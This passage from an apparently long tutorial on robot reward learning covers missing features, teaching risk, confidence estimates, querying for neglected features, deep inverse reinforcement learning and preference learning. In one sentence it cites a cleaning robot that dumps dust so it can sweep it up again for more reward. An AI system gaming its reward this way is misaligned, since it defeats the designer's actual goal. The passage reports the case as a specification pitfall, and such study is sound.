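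A feature can also be too narrow or too broad. In an example from *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a person demonstrates keeping a coffee cup away from a laptop. The person means that liquids should stay away from anything water can damage, but the robot learns to avoid laptops, so it would still carry coffee over a phone. In a scenario from *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a laptop feature would be too broad, because the robot needs to avoid the laptop only if the cup is open. If closeness to the laptop were its only feature, the robot would take the same detour with a sealed cup.

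Adding a separate feature for whether the cup is open doesn't solve this in a linear reward. If the cup stays open or closed for the whole trip, that feature adds the same amount to every route of equal duration, so it can't change how those routes rank. The designer needs a feature that equals closeness to the laptop when the cup is open and zero when it is closed. A neural network given both measurements could learn this combination.

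How broad a feature should be depends on the person's purpose, so always choosing the broader one doesn't work. Amin and colleagues describe someone who shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush. The demonstration looks the same whether the person is packing for an art class or setting aside painting supplies. For the art class, modelling clay should go in the bag too, but for painting supplies, the easel should go in and the clay should stay out.

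Finally, a feature can measure something other than what its name suggests. In the 2020 experiments, the table feature added up the hand's distance from the table at every waypoint. The best path by that measure drops to the table immediately and then runs along just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural to them. The robot couldn't clearly infer from one such demonstration that the person cared about the table, although it could from all 12 together.

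### How much can a missing feature cost?

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, put a number on the danger. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features φ, with a weight vector w* of length 1. The learner sees only Aφ, where A is a matrix that drops some features or blends them together. Some changes in φ leave Aφ exactly as it was, so the learner can't see them. The teaching risk is the largest change in true reward that an invisible change of length 1 can cause:

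ρ(A; w*) = max w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

A risk of 0 means the learner misses nothing that affects the reward, and a risk of 1 means it misses everything that does.

For example, suppose the two features are height and closeness to the laptop, with true weights of (−0.6, −0.8). A robot that sees only height has A = (1, 0). It can't detect changes in closeness alone, so the teaching risk is 0.8. If the designer had included only closeness, the risk would be 0.6.

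Suppose the owner demonstrates a path with feature totals of (3, 2). The robot matches the height total but goes over the laptop, for totals of (3, 6). The robot can't tell the two paths apart, but their true rewards are −3.4 and −6.6. Haug and colleagues prove that if a learner matches its teacher perfectly on everything it can see, the gap in true reward is at most the teaching risk times the distance between the two sets of totals. Here that bound is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, which is exactly the gap.

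If the match is only approximate, the limit on the gap has two parts:

gap < ε/σ + ρD

ε is an upper limit on the mismatch in what the learner sees, σ measures how faithfully A preserves the changes that are visible, and D is the greatest distance between any two achievable sets of totals. More demonstrations can reduce ε, but they do nothing to the second part. Only better features reduce that.

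The number of features does not reliably predict teaching risk. Suppose the robot has one sensor that reports the sum of height and closeness, so A = (1, 1). It misses only changes in which the two exactly offset each other, and its teaching risk is about 0.14, compared with 0.8 for the robot that measures height alone. A single feature equal to the true reward would reduce the risk to zero, but a designer who could write that feature would not need reward learning.

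A missing feature also makes competent people look careless. If the achievable totals, measured relative to an average path, fill a disc of radius 1, the owner's best path is at (−0.6, −0.8). The robot sees a height of −0.6 when −1 was possible, as if the owner had tried to keep the cup low and fallen short. The only weight on height that makes the owner's path optimal is zero, which makes every path optimal. Haug and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the teaching risk is above zero and the set of achievable totals has a smooth boundary. It need not happen if the robot has only a few routes to choose from. A robot can use this apparent carelessness as one clue that it is missing a feature.

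The best demonstration may even be a poor way to teach such a learner. Haug and colleagues imagine a row of five squares with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a learner that can tell only whether it is on the middle square. An expert would go to the right-hand end and move back and forth between the last two squares. The learner sees only that the expert avoids the middle, so it may go to the left-hand end, where the rewards are worst. If the expert instead moves between the middle square and the one to its right, the expert earns less, but the learner will at worst move between the middle square and the one to its left, where the reward is −0.5.

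Haug and colleagues also tested learners with randomly chosen blind spots on gridworlds with 100 features. Performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, but many learners did well even when the risk was fairly high, so the limit is often too pessimistic. A learner that can recognise one good place can stay there without knowing about the others. Calculating the risk also requires the true weights, so the measure is more useful to a teacher or an analyst than to a household robot.

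### Why can't the designer write a better list?

Some features are missing because the designer overlooked them. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, repeat a classic example of a cleaning robot whose reward is the amount of dust it collects. The robot earns the most reward by dumping the dust on the floor and sweeping it up again. A designer who sees this happen can add a penalty for dumping dust. Similarly, a feature for closeness to the child's painting from the last section is easy to write once someone mentions the painting. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* uses people's language corrections to specify features after the robot is deployed.

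Other aspects are easy to name but hard to code. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of robot runs and let them compare each pair on any aspects they chose, in their own words. For a task in which a robot used a spatula to move toast to a plate, people used 41 different labels across 295 pairs. Some of these may be synonyms, as "speed" and "fast" would be, so 41 probably overstates the number of aspects. An engineer would still struggle to code many such judgements. For example, a person can easily see whether a fold in a pair of shorts has wrinkles, but an engineer can't compute this as a distance between two known points.

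The criteria also changed as the robot improved. Early in the shorts task, the annotator judged whether each fold happened. Once folding was reliable, the annotator judged wrinkles and final alignment instead. A designer who writes the list before the robot can fold anything may therefore leave out what people will care about later.

Keeping the aspects separate seems to help. On four real tasks, the method of Torne and colleagues beat the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points. In a simulated task, they gave the method that asks for one overall preference the same number of comparisons as their own, and the lead was much smaller (84% success against 79%).

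Even when engineers can measure one aspect of a result, they may need people to judge the result as a whole. *How to Peel with a Knife* (2026) measures the local thickness of a peel from the robot's sensors. It also uses a human score for overall thickness, length and continuity, and counts a peel as successful only if that score is above 3.

The hardest aspects to write as features are those that people recognise but can't name. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) discusses a simulated humanoid whose hand-written reward combines factors such as speed and control force. It learns to run at the required speed, but unnaturally. People can see that something is wrong with the motion, but most couldn't write down the missing terms. Guan and colleagues attribute this to tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully put into words.

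A task is ineffable if people can recognise good performance but can't fully state or measure it. Carrying coffee doesn't become ineffable because the designer forgot a feature for the laptop, since the designer can add it. Walking naturally fits the definition much better, and folding shorts well is somewhere in between.

### Asking for "softer" without defining it

Guan and colleagues argue that most tasks mix explicit and tacit knowledge. Someone who can't define a natural walk can still ask a household robot to walk more softly and take smaller steps at night. A relative behavioural attribute is a learned score for a quality such as softness or step size.

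In their main method, engineers first rank clips of behaviour by an attribute such as softness. They fit the noisily rational formula to these rankings, using it to model which clip is softer rather than, as usual, which clip a person prefers. This gives every clip a softness score. A second model learns a reward that is highest when the robot's scores are closest to a chosen target. The user watches the robot and asks for more or less of an attribute, and the system adjusts the target by binary search. Softness therefore doesn't need a fixed weight, which would treat more of it as always better or always worse.

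About 200 labelled clips were enough to learn two attributes at once. Guan and colleagues then tried to reach 20 target behaviours in each of four simulated tasks. Their main method succeeded at least 80% of the time. When it did, it needed an average of 2.5 to 6.4 rounds of feedback, depending on the task and on how they represented the attributes. Learning from comparisons took an average of 85 to 162 labels on three tasks and almost always failed on the fourth. These counts exclude the engineers' labelling, which is worthwhile only if enough users share the same attributes.

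Guan and colleagues tested their method only on qualities they could already measure at least roughly, because they used coded measures of the attributes to check whether the robot had reached a target. Their experiments therefore don't show that the method can capture qualities nobody can code. For a more pleasant lane change, for example, the attributes were how sharply the car steered and how far it was from the following vehicle, but a passenger's comfort may depend on other things. The method has to learn whatever nobody names, such as what makes a walk look natural, from the clips.

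### Raw observations, feature sets and embeddings

If people can't list everything that matters, a robot could instead learn directly from its cameras and joint sensors. It could also learn an embedding, which is a short list of numbers that a neural network works out for itself, and which need not correspond to anything a person would name. Bobu and colleagues compared these options in a 2024 review of more than 100 papers. They want a robot's representation of a task to include everything that matters to the person and nothing else, to take little human effort, and to be understandable. They measure how well it matches the person's own representation as:

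alignment = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ dim(φ_R)

φ_R is the robot's representation, φ_H is the person's, and the sum runs over possible situations. F is the linear translation from one to the other that leaves the least error, and λ sets the penalty for a large representation. The translation has to be linear because a complicated one would take a lot of data to learn. A camera image may contain everything needed to locate the laptop, for example, but a weighted sum of its pixels won't give the distance to the cup.

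Unlike teaching risk, this formula ignores how much the person cares about each aspect. It also can't be calculated directly, since φ_H is in the person's head. Bobu and colleagues offer it as a way to compare approaches, and the main trade-offs they find are these:

| Representation | What it can miss | Where the human effort goes | Can people understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Only what the sensors miss | Large, varied sets of task data | No |
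| Feature set | Anything nobody added | Writing or teaching each feature | Yes |
| Embedding learned without human labels | Anything its training task didn't require | Designing the training task | Perhaps, if they designed it |
| Embedding learned with human input | Anything the input didn't cover | Giving the input | Perhaps, if they designed it |

They found only three studies that measured alignment. In one, by Tucker and colleagues, embeddings trained with human task data were up to 60% better aligned than raw observations. In another, features that people had taught one at a time had a third of the error of raw observations, but the advantage disappeared when the features were noisy. In the third, embeddings learned without human input beat raw observations if they separated the right aspects, and were significantly worse if they didn't. None of these comparisons tested a list of features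 written by an expert, so they support hand-written features only indirectly.

### When a hand-written list is enough

Replacing hand-written features still requires the designer's judgement. As Bobu and colleagues point out, someone has to choose the training task for an embedding, or the range of practice tasks for a robot meant to adapt quickly to new ones. These choices can leave out laptops, just as a hand-written list can. The omission is much harder to find in a neural network than in a list of four features that anyone can read.

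The other advantage is needing less data, as described in the first section. When the robot in the 2020 experiments did have a laptop feature, 10 of the 12 participants conveyed their preference clearly with a single demonstration. By contrast, *Masked IRL* (2025) notes that learning one reward function from comparisons often takes thousands of queries. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large.

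Hand-written rewards work best when people already know the criteria. Guan and colleagues note that engineers write rewards directly for almost all simulators and for industrial systems such as self-driving vehicle control. If a factory arm has to stay 20 centimetres from a fixture, keep its grip below a set force and finish in eight seconds, an engineer can turn each requirement into a feature. People don't write such specifications for a kitchen table, so the owner may notice that a feature is missing only when the robot is already holding coffee over the table.

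## How can a robot tell that its features are the problem?

A robot can keep a probability for every possible set of weights instead of making a single best guess. If it is unsure what its owner wants, it can then move cautiously or ask for help. This is not enough to prevent the failures in the last section, because the probabilities only rank the rewards that the robot can represent and don't show whether any of them fits.

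Suppose height is the coffee robot's only feature, and the robot starts out considering two rewards equally likely, one that favours low paths and one that favours high paths. The owner then demonstrates a route around the laptop. If the first reward gives this route a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.4, Bayes' rule makes the robot 67% sure of the first. If the probabilities are 0.002 and 0.001, both rewards explain the demonstration very badly, but the robot is still 67% sure of the first, because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. Ten similar demonstrations would make it 99.9% sure that the owner wants the cup low.

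Bobu and colleagues made this argument in 2020 and proposed using β, the noisily rational model's measure of how reliably people choose, as the robot's confidence in its features. They estimate β from the person's input instead of fixing it in advance. If the robot can explain that input only by assuming that the person acted almost at random, its features are probably missing something.

### Confidence from demonstrations

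In the first section, route A went straight over the laptop and route B went around it, with height totals of 0.6 and 0.8. Now add route C, which passes over the laptop higher up and has a height total of 1.0. The owner demonstrates B. A robot whose only feature is height can give it a weight of −1 or +1, and β could be 0 (random choice) or 10 (careful choice). These are the probabilities that the owner would pick B:

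| Height weight | β = 0 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 33% | 12% |
| +1 | 33% | 12% |

A careful owner who wanted the cup low would usually choose A, and one who wanted it high would usually choose C. B is more likely to come from random choice than from either of these owners. If all four combinations start out equally likely, one demonstration of B raises the probability that β is 0 to 74%, and three raise it to 96%. The two weights remain equally likely.

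Route B totals 1.1 on laptop distance, and the other two routes total 0.8. If the robot also has a feature for laptop distance, a reward that depends only on that feature gives B a probability of 91% at β = 10, so the robot can explain the demonstration without assuming that the owner is careless.

In general, the robot updates a joint belief over the weights and β:

b_new(θ, β) ∝ P(τ | θ, β) · b_old(θ, β)

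The robot can flag its features as the problem if the most likely β is below a chosen threshold for every weight vector θ. The weight vectors must all have the same length, for the reason given in the first section.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already used a related warning sign in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They studied a robot that infers weights from a person's orders and then decides whether to obey. If the robot uses the weights that make the orders most likely, with a generous cap on their size, it will follow the first order whenever some weights make that order the best action. A robot that would refuse the first order is therefore probably missing a feature, and Milli and colleagues have it defer to the person. The height-only robot would show this sign if its first order were to take route B, because no height weight makes B the best route.

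A real arm has too many possible routes to list, so Bobu and colleagues approximated them with 1,500 sampled trajectories. They considered 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. When a computer-generated demonstration was ideal for keeping the cup near the table, which the robot had a feature for, the robot found the right weights and the highest β. A person's less tidy demonstration of the same behaviour led to the right weights with a lower β. When the ideal demonstration showed how to stay away from a person, which the robot had no feature for, the robot's belief spread almost evenly over the weights and settled on the lowest β.

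Data from 12 people showed a similar pattern. When they steered the cup away from a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, a single good demonstration gave a β, the robot's confidence, of about 100. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered β to about 1 because two people had passed too close to the laptop, but the robot still found the right weights. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, β was low, and it fell further with all 12 demonstrations.

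The exception was the case from the last section, where a route misled the robot because it happened to avoid both the laptop and the person. Adding the routes that did not avoid the laptop lowered the robot's confidence, so varied demonstrations can expose a false explanation that a single demonstration supports.

### Confidence from pushes

A push leaves no time to update a full joint belief, so Bobu and colleagues assume that a person first decides how the features should change and then tries to achieve this with little effort. The robot works out the smallest push that would have changed its features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

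β̂ = k / (2λ(‖a_H‖² − ‖a*‖²))

Here a_H is the person's push, a* is the smallest push with the same effect on the features, k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is the penalty on effort. The more effort a_H takes beyond what a* requires, the lower β̂ is.

Suppose the owner pushes the cup sideways, away from the laptop, with a force of 4. The push also lifts the cup with a force of 1, and the owner's hand slips forwards with a force of 0.5. The squared effort is 16 + 1 + 0.25 = 17.25. If sideways force changes only closeness to the laptop and upward force changes only height, and if k is 3 and λ is 1, the estimates are:

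| Robot's features | Smallest squared effort | Wasted effort | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1 | 16.25 | 0.09 |
| Height and closeness | 17 | 0.25 | 6 |

If a robot's only feature is height, a person correcting it appears to be using a great deal of force to lift a cup slightly. With the laptop feature, almost none of that force looks wasted.

These numbers mean little until the robot knows what values to expect. Bobu and colleagues asked another 12 people to push the arm once per run to change a specific feature, such as the cup's angle. They then calculated β̂ for robots that did and didn't have that feature. It was significantly higher when the robot had the feature (p = 0.0017). From these data, a robot can estimate p, the probability that its features explain a given push, and scale its usual update accordingly:

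θ_new = θ_old + α p (Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ))

If p is 1, the robot learns from the push as usual, and if p is 0, it learns nothing. In the last section, ten pushes away from the laptop brought the height-only robot's weight from −1 to zero. If p were 0.1 each time, the robot would still learn something false, but it would take 100 pushes.

In the 12-person study from the last section, participants corrected either the cup's height or its angle on the real arm, and the robot had the relevant feature in half of the tasks. When the feature was missing, the scaled update kept the robot closer to the target behaviour, and its weights shifted less (p = 0.0025). When the feature was present, the update's extra caution made no significant difference to how close the robot came to the target (p = 0.9991).

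Participants agreed that the robot learned fewer unintended lessons (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push about the cup's angle still hasn't learned to keep the cup upright. In 2022, Bobu and colleagues instead used a low β̂ as the signal to ask a person to teach the missing feature.

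### Clumsy input or a missing feature?

Now suppose the owner doesn't care about the laptop and wants the cup slightly higher, but drags it a long way sideways while lifting it. The forces are the same as before, so the height-only robot again calculates a β̂ of 0.09. This time its features are sufficient, so it should learn from the push but will mostly ignore it. No method that looks at this push alone can tell the two cases apart.

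Pushing harder also lowers β̂. If the owner pushes twice as hard in the same direction, the wasted effort quadruples and β̂ falls to a quarter of its value. Someone with unsteady hands might therefore get low scores even from a robot with a complete feature set. In the data from Bobu and colleagues, pushes that the features couldn't explain had values near zero, while those they could explain varied widely with how well people pushed. A low β̂ could therefore come from missing features or from the way the person pushed, though a high one suggests that the features are adequate.

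Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. They consider it a bigger problem when the robot makes the opposite mistake, explaining the input fairly well with the wrong features and treating the rest as noise. A more flexible reward function makes this mistake more likely, because a flexible enough function can explain almost any single demonstration. Moving to a neural network may therefore make a wrong explanation harder to detect.

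More input helps if it is varied. A clumsy person's mistakes will often differ from one push to the next, whereas someone who cares about the laptop will keep pushing the arm away from it, wherever it is. The robot can also learn more if someone rearranges the scene. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, the researchers put a cup beside a laptop, although the robot only needed to avoid the laptop. Moving the arm away from both objects didn't show which one mattered, and none of the four models they tested identified it. The researchers then kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop out of its way, so only the laptop could explain the change. With these examples, one model learned a feature close to the right one. The researchers recorded all the examples themselves, so it is unclear whether ordinary users would give such clear ones.

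### Features that demonstrations neglect

A robot can have a feature for laptop distance and still learn the wrong weight for it, because the owner was concentrating on something else. The robot can't tell from the separate β values in the first section whether that owner cares about the laptop, so it has to ask. Merker and colleagues developed ambiguity-sensitive querying for this. The robot finds the features that the owner probably neglected and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

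The robot starts by measuring how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A feature the owner is attending to will vary little, while a neglected one can vary widely. For example, if the owner is neglecting the cup's distance from the laptop, that distance might be 10 centimetres in one demonstration and 50 in the next.

Whether a variance is large depends on the feature's units and on the scene. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate a person for each possible combination of features, who attends to those features and ignores the rest. They repeatedly draw ten demonstrations from each simulated person and calculate each feature's variance. This gives the robot two reference distributions of variance for each feature, one for when people attend to it and one for when they don't.

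The robot then compares every possible set of neglected features. Suppose the observed variance in laptop distance is five times as likely if the owner neglected the laptop, and the observed variance in cup angle is four times as likely if the owner attended to the angle. If all four sets start out equally likely, the results are:

| Neglected features | Relative likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
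| Laptop distance | 5 × 4 = 20 | 67% |
| Both | 5 × 1 = 5 | 17% |
| Neither | 1 × 4 = 4 | 13% |
| Cup angle | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3% |

The robot picks the most probable set and inserts it into a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". It then asks the owner to demonstrate the task again with that feature in mind.

The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, and features that nobody cares about also vary a lot. When Merker and colleagues added distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, they had GPT-5.2 remove features a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task. This keeps the questions short, but the robot would never ask about the bowl, even if its owner had an unusual preference about it.

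Low variance can also be misleading. If the laptop is always at the far edge of the table, the cup may pass it at about the same distance every time, whether or not the owner cares about that distance. Merker and colleagues list such poor coverage as one reason demonstrations fail to teach a feature, but a test based on variance could wrongly indicate that the owner cares about the distance.

### Weighting the new demonstrations

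If the robot simply pooled the old and new demonstrations, the old ones would still suggest that laptop distance hardly matters. The new ones could also cause trouble, because an owner who is concentrating on the laptop may let the cup tilt. Merker and colleagues therefore fit one set of reward weights to all the demonstrations but use different β values for each batch:

| Batch | β for laptop distance | β for the other features |
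|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | Low | High |
| New demonstrations | High | Low |

With a low β, the model expects a feature to vary whatever its weight is, so the variation says little about the person's preference.

In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features and received up to five more. When one feature was neglected, choosing the question by variance beat choosing it at random for all four features, most clearly for the laptop, person and cup-angle features. When the simulated person neglected table height, the learned reward was good from the start because attending to the other three features also happened to keep the arm low, so a neglected feature doesn't always need a question. These simulated people attended to or ignored each feature exactly as the method assumes, which made them easier to interpret than real people.

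### Where did the improvement come from?

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm to carry a mug. Everyone learned beforehand that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. The original demonstrations came from a fixed set that neglected either the person or the laptop, and each participant added three demonstrations per task under each of three conditions. In the first, the robot only asked for a demonstration; in the second, it first showed how it would do the task; and in the third, it named the neglected feature.

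| Before the new demonstrations | Change in normalised reward | Mental and physical workload (0–100) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Explanation naming the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The explanation did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001 for both), both of which made the reward slightly worse on average. The improvement was small, about 2% of the range of rewards among the test trajectories. Workload and preference did not differ significantly. People still had to guide the same arm through the same task three times, so knowing what to focus on saved them little physical effort.

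But the comparison changes both whether people got an explanation and how their demonstrations were analysed. Merker and colleagues used the special β values only in the explanation condition, since only there had the robot told people what to focus on. When they analysed the same explained demonstrations without those values, the change in reward went from +0.021 to −0.017, about as bad as in the other conditions. When they used the special values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183), although the explanation condition still did slightly better.

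This suggests that most of the gain came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations, not from people giving better ones. With only 12 participants, though, the study could have missed a modest improvement in the demonstrations. The question is still useful because it gives the robot a reason to assume that the next demonstrations are about the laptop.

People responded to the explanation. They reported emphasising the named feature in 23 of 24 cases, whereas after watching the robot they missed the neglected feature in 9 of 24. Their other features also varied more, as expected if they were paying less attention to them. But the average distance from the laptop barely changed. The feature's value, which increases with distance, averaged 0.380 with the explanation and 0.378 without guidance.

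Merker and colleagues found that people understood the sentence in two ways. Some thought the robot needed to see a safe working distance, so they brought the mug closer to the laptop than before. Others thought they were being asked to keep the mug as far away as possible. The spread between participants more than doubled, from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137 with it. Merker and colleagues suggest showing people the intended behaviour as well as naming the feature.

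The robot in the experiment also always named the correct feature, so the study tested the question but not the variance method that would normally choose the feature. And because participants knew that all four features mattered, the study didn't cover an owner who doesn't care about the laptop. If the robot asks such an owner to focus on the laptop, the owner may politely steer around it, and the robot will learn a preference the owner doesn't have. Merker and colleagues propose that the robot first ask whether the feature matters, and request demonstrations only if the answer is yes.

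## Can a robot learn the reward without hand-written features?

If nobody has written a feature for laptop distance, a robot can't ask about it or learn from the answer. One way around this is to replace the list of features with a neural network that computes the reward directly from the state or from camera images. The network then has to learn what to measure from the examples people give it.

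### Replacing the list with a network

Researchers first tried to extend the list of features automatically. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2007), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, trained a simple model to distinguish a planner's paths from demonstrated ones, then added that model to the reward as a new feature. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built features as logical combinations of simpler measurements, such as "near the laptop and the cup is open". A designer still had to supply the simpler measurements. Later, researchers used neural networks to build the features. Finn, Levine and Abbeel's *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) trained one from demonstrations on a real robot arm.

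Deep inverse reinforcement learning keeps the loop from the first section but replaces the weighted sum with a network. The network gives each state a score, and a trajectory's reward is the total over its states. The robot samples trajectories that the current network rates highly. Training then raises the scores of states in the demonstrations and lowers the scores of states in the samples, and the loop repeats until the robot's own trajectories resemble the demonstrations. In symbols, the network's parameters ψ move in the direction

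∇R(τ_demo) − average of ∇R(τ) over the samples

where ∇R is the change in ψ that raises a trajectory's reward fastest. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∇R is just the list of feature totals, which gives back the first section's update.

The owner demonstrates route B, the only one of the last section's three routes (A, B and C) that goes around the laptop. The untrained network scores all three at 0, so the robot gives each a 1/3 probability of being demonstrated. With a step size of 1, and assuming that training can change each route's score separately, the first training step raises B's score by 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and lowers the other two scores by 1/3 each.

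| Steps | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| 1 | −0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 58% |
| 2 | −0.55 | 1.09 | −0.55 | 72% |

The changes get smaller as the model assigns B a higher probability. In a real network, the same parameters score every state, so the routes' scores can't change independently. All three routes start at the same shelf, for example, so the demonstration raises the shelf's score and the samples lower it by the same amount. The network learns only from the places where the routes differ.

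### Many networks fit the same demonstrations

Suppose the laptop is on the right side of the table in every demonstration, and the owner always carries the cup along the left. A network might learn to score distance from the laptop or distance from the table's right edge.

| Laptop's position | Route | Laptop network | Right-edge network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (as demonstrated) | Left | 1 | 1 |
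| Right (as demonstrated) | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Left (new) | Left | 0 | 1 |
| Left (new) | Right | 1 | 0 |

The two networks explain the demonstrations equally well, so training doesn't favor the first. Once someone moves the laptop, a robot using the second network will carry the coffee over it. A hand-written list with laptop distance and no table-edge feature would have ruled out the second explanation. Without such a list, the demonstrator has to move the laptop around while collecting demonstrations to rule it out.

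### Learning from comparisons

Networks can also learn from comparisons, and the training is simpler. A demonstration competes with every trajectory the person could have shown, which is why the robot has to sample. A comparison has just two options, so the noisily rational formula reduces to

P(preferred) = σ(R(preferred) − R(other)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and training minimises the loss −log P(preferred), added up over all the comparisons.

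For example, suppose the network scores route A at 1.0 and route B at 0.4, and the owner says B is better. The predicted probability of that answer was σ(−0.6) = 0.35, so the loss is 1.04. A step of size 1 moves each score by 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, raising B to 1.05 and lowering A to 0.35. The probability of the owner's answer is now 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If the predicted probability had already been 0.99, the scores would have moved by only 0.01. Adding the same constant to both scores would not change the probability or the loss, because both depend only on the difference between the scores.

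A designer can combine hand-written features with learned ones. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), Katz, Maleki and colleagues kept four hand-written features for a simulated car (staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions) and added a fifth that a small neural network learned from comparisons. Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of trajectories for training and 75 more for testing. With the learned feature, the reward predicted the test answers 2% to 21% better for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-written features already predicted best.

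The gain was also visible in the driving. With the four hand-written features, the best trajectories for almost all the drivers were nearly identical. When the fifth feature was added, they differed from person to person, and all but one stayed on the road and avoided collisions. The exception was the trajectory for the driver whose training had failed.

Katz and colleagues plotted one driver's learned feature to see what it measured. It peaked when the car pointed straight down the road, fell near the other car, and was highest just to that car's left. The feature mixed several aspects of driving and had no obvious name. It also didn't distinguish being in front of the other car from being behind it, because the network's inputs included the distance between the cars but not which was ahead. When the researchers added an input that did, the plot showed that this driver preferred to be in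 front, which the first set of inputs had hidden much as a missing feature would.

### Comparing each input with its neighbours

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey turn every kind of physical input into comparisons. They assume that whatever a person does is better than slight variations of it. For a demonstration, the robot adds smooth random wobbles to the path and trains the network to score the original above the wobbly copies. For a correction, it trains the network to score the corrected stretch above both the robot's original motion and wobbly copies of the correction. When a person ranks trajectories, the ranking already provides the comparisons. The network is trained on all of these comparisons with the pairwise loss above.

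This avoids most of the work in deep inverse reinforcement learning, because the robot makes the alternatives by bending the human's path instead of searching for trajectories that score well under the current reward. It then finds its own path by numerical optimisation, with no trial and error around people. However, the bent copies stay close to what the person showed, so the network learns little from them about the far side of the table. The assumption that the person's path is better than the copies also may not hold for someone who is clumsy with the arm.

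Mehta and Losey train three networks on the same data from different random starting points, and use their disagreements to choose questions. Suppose two networks are 90% sure that the left route is better and the third is 90% sure that the right one is. Asking the owner would give 0.48 bits of information about which network is correct. If all three are 90% sure of the left, or all three are at 50%, the answer would give no information because the networks make the same prediction. This method helps with the laptop and the table edge only if one network happens to learn the laptop explanation and another learns the table-edge explanation.

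In simulation, the method did about as well as a robot that had every relevant feature and received the same number of inputs (p = 0.548 for the difference). The method used two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings, and did better with this mix than with six inputs of only one or two kinds.

They then asked 15 people to teach a real arm, in three groups of five. One group taught it to carry a cup close to the table, one to keep away from the person, and one to scoop and then pour. Everyone tried four learning methods, with six inputs for each. They measured regret, or lost reward.

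| Compared with | Table | Keeping away | Scooping and pouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | Lower regret | Lower regret | Lower regret |
| Demonstrations plus rankings, a method built for Atari games | Lower regret | Lower regret | Lower regret |
| Copying the person's actions | No clear difference | Lower regret | No clear difference |

Participants rated the unified method the best learner of the four and preferred it to the first two alternatives. They did not significantly prefer it to copying, but with only five people per task, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage. Sessions with the first two alternatives took more than 15 minutes, compared with about 10 for the other two methods, which may have affected the ratings.

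Another experiment by Mehta and Losey shows when going without features pays. They simulated 500 people whose rewards were different mixtures of three features, and gave the robot one demonstration and ten comparisons. A method that knew all three features beat the network. When they took one feature away, that method got worse with every additional comparison, just as the height-only robot did in the third section, and the network overtook it. (They also tested the network against features that people had taught, which the next section covers.)

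### Letting people name what they are judging

A network trained on overall preferences gives each robot run a single score without explaining it. Freeform Preference Learning, by Torne and colleagues, restores some of the benefits of a feature list by having people compare two runs on aspects they name themselves. The network takes the name of an aspect as an extra input, so it can score the same run separately for "speed" and "hygiene". Training applies the same pairwise loss once for each named aspect. Each name then works much like a learned feature, and because the names are in ordinary language, the network can treat "fast" and "speed" as related.

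The robot doesn't add these scores up and maximise the total. Torne and colleagues label every recorded run with its scores and train a policy to reproduce runs given their labels. When they want good behaviour, they ask for high scores. They tested this with 20 runs per method on each of four real tasks:

| Task | Copying successful runs | One overall preference | Named aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
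| Setting a table | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Plating toast with a spatula | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 29% | 19% | 81% |

The toast task shows why a single overall preference can fail. If one run plates the toast with the robot's fingers and another uses the spatula but drops the toast, people can't clearly say which is better, so the network learns little from their answers. The cube task somewhat favors the method with named aspects, because those aspects include which bowl the cube went into, while a single overall score doesn't specify which bowl to use this time. Without that task, named aspects average 73%, and copying successful runs averages 40%.

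A policy can also combine the separate scores in ways that the recorded runs did not. In a simulated task, the recorded runs included both fast and slow placements of a nut on the left peg, but only slow placements on the right. When asked for high speed and the right peg, the policy took 253 steps on average, compared with 396 for a policy trained on overall preferences.

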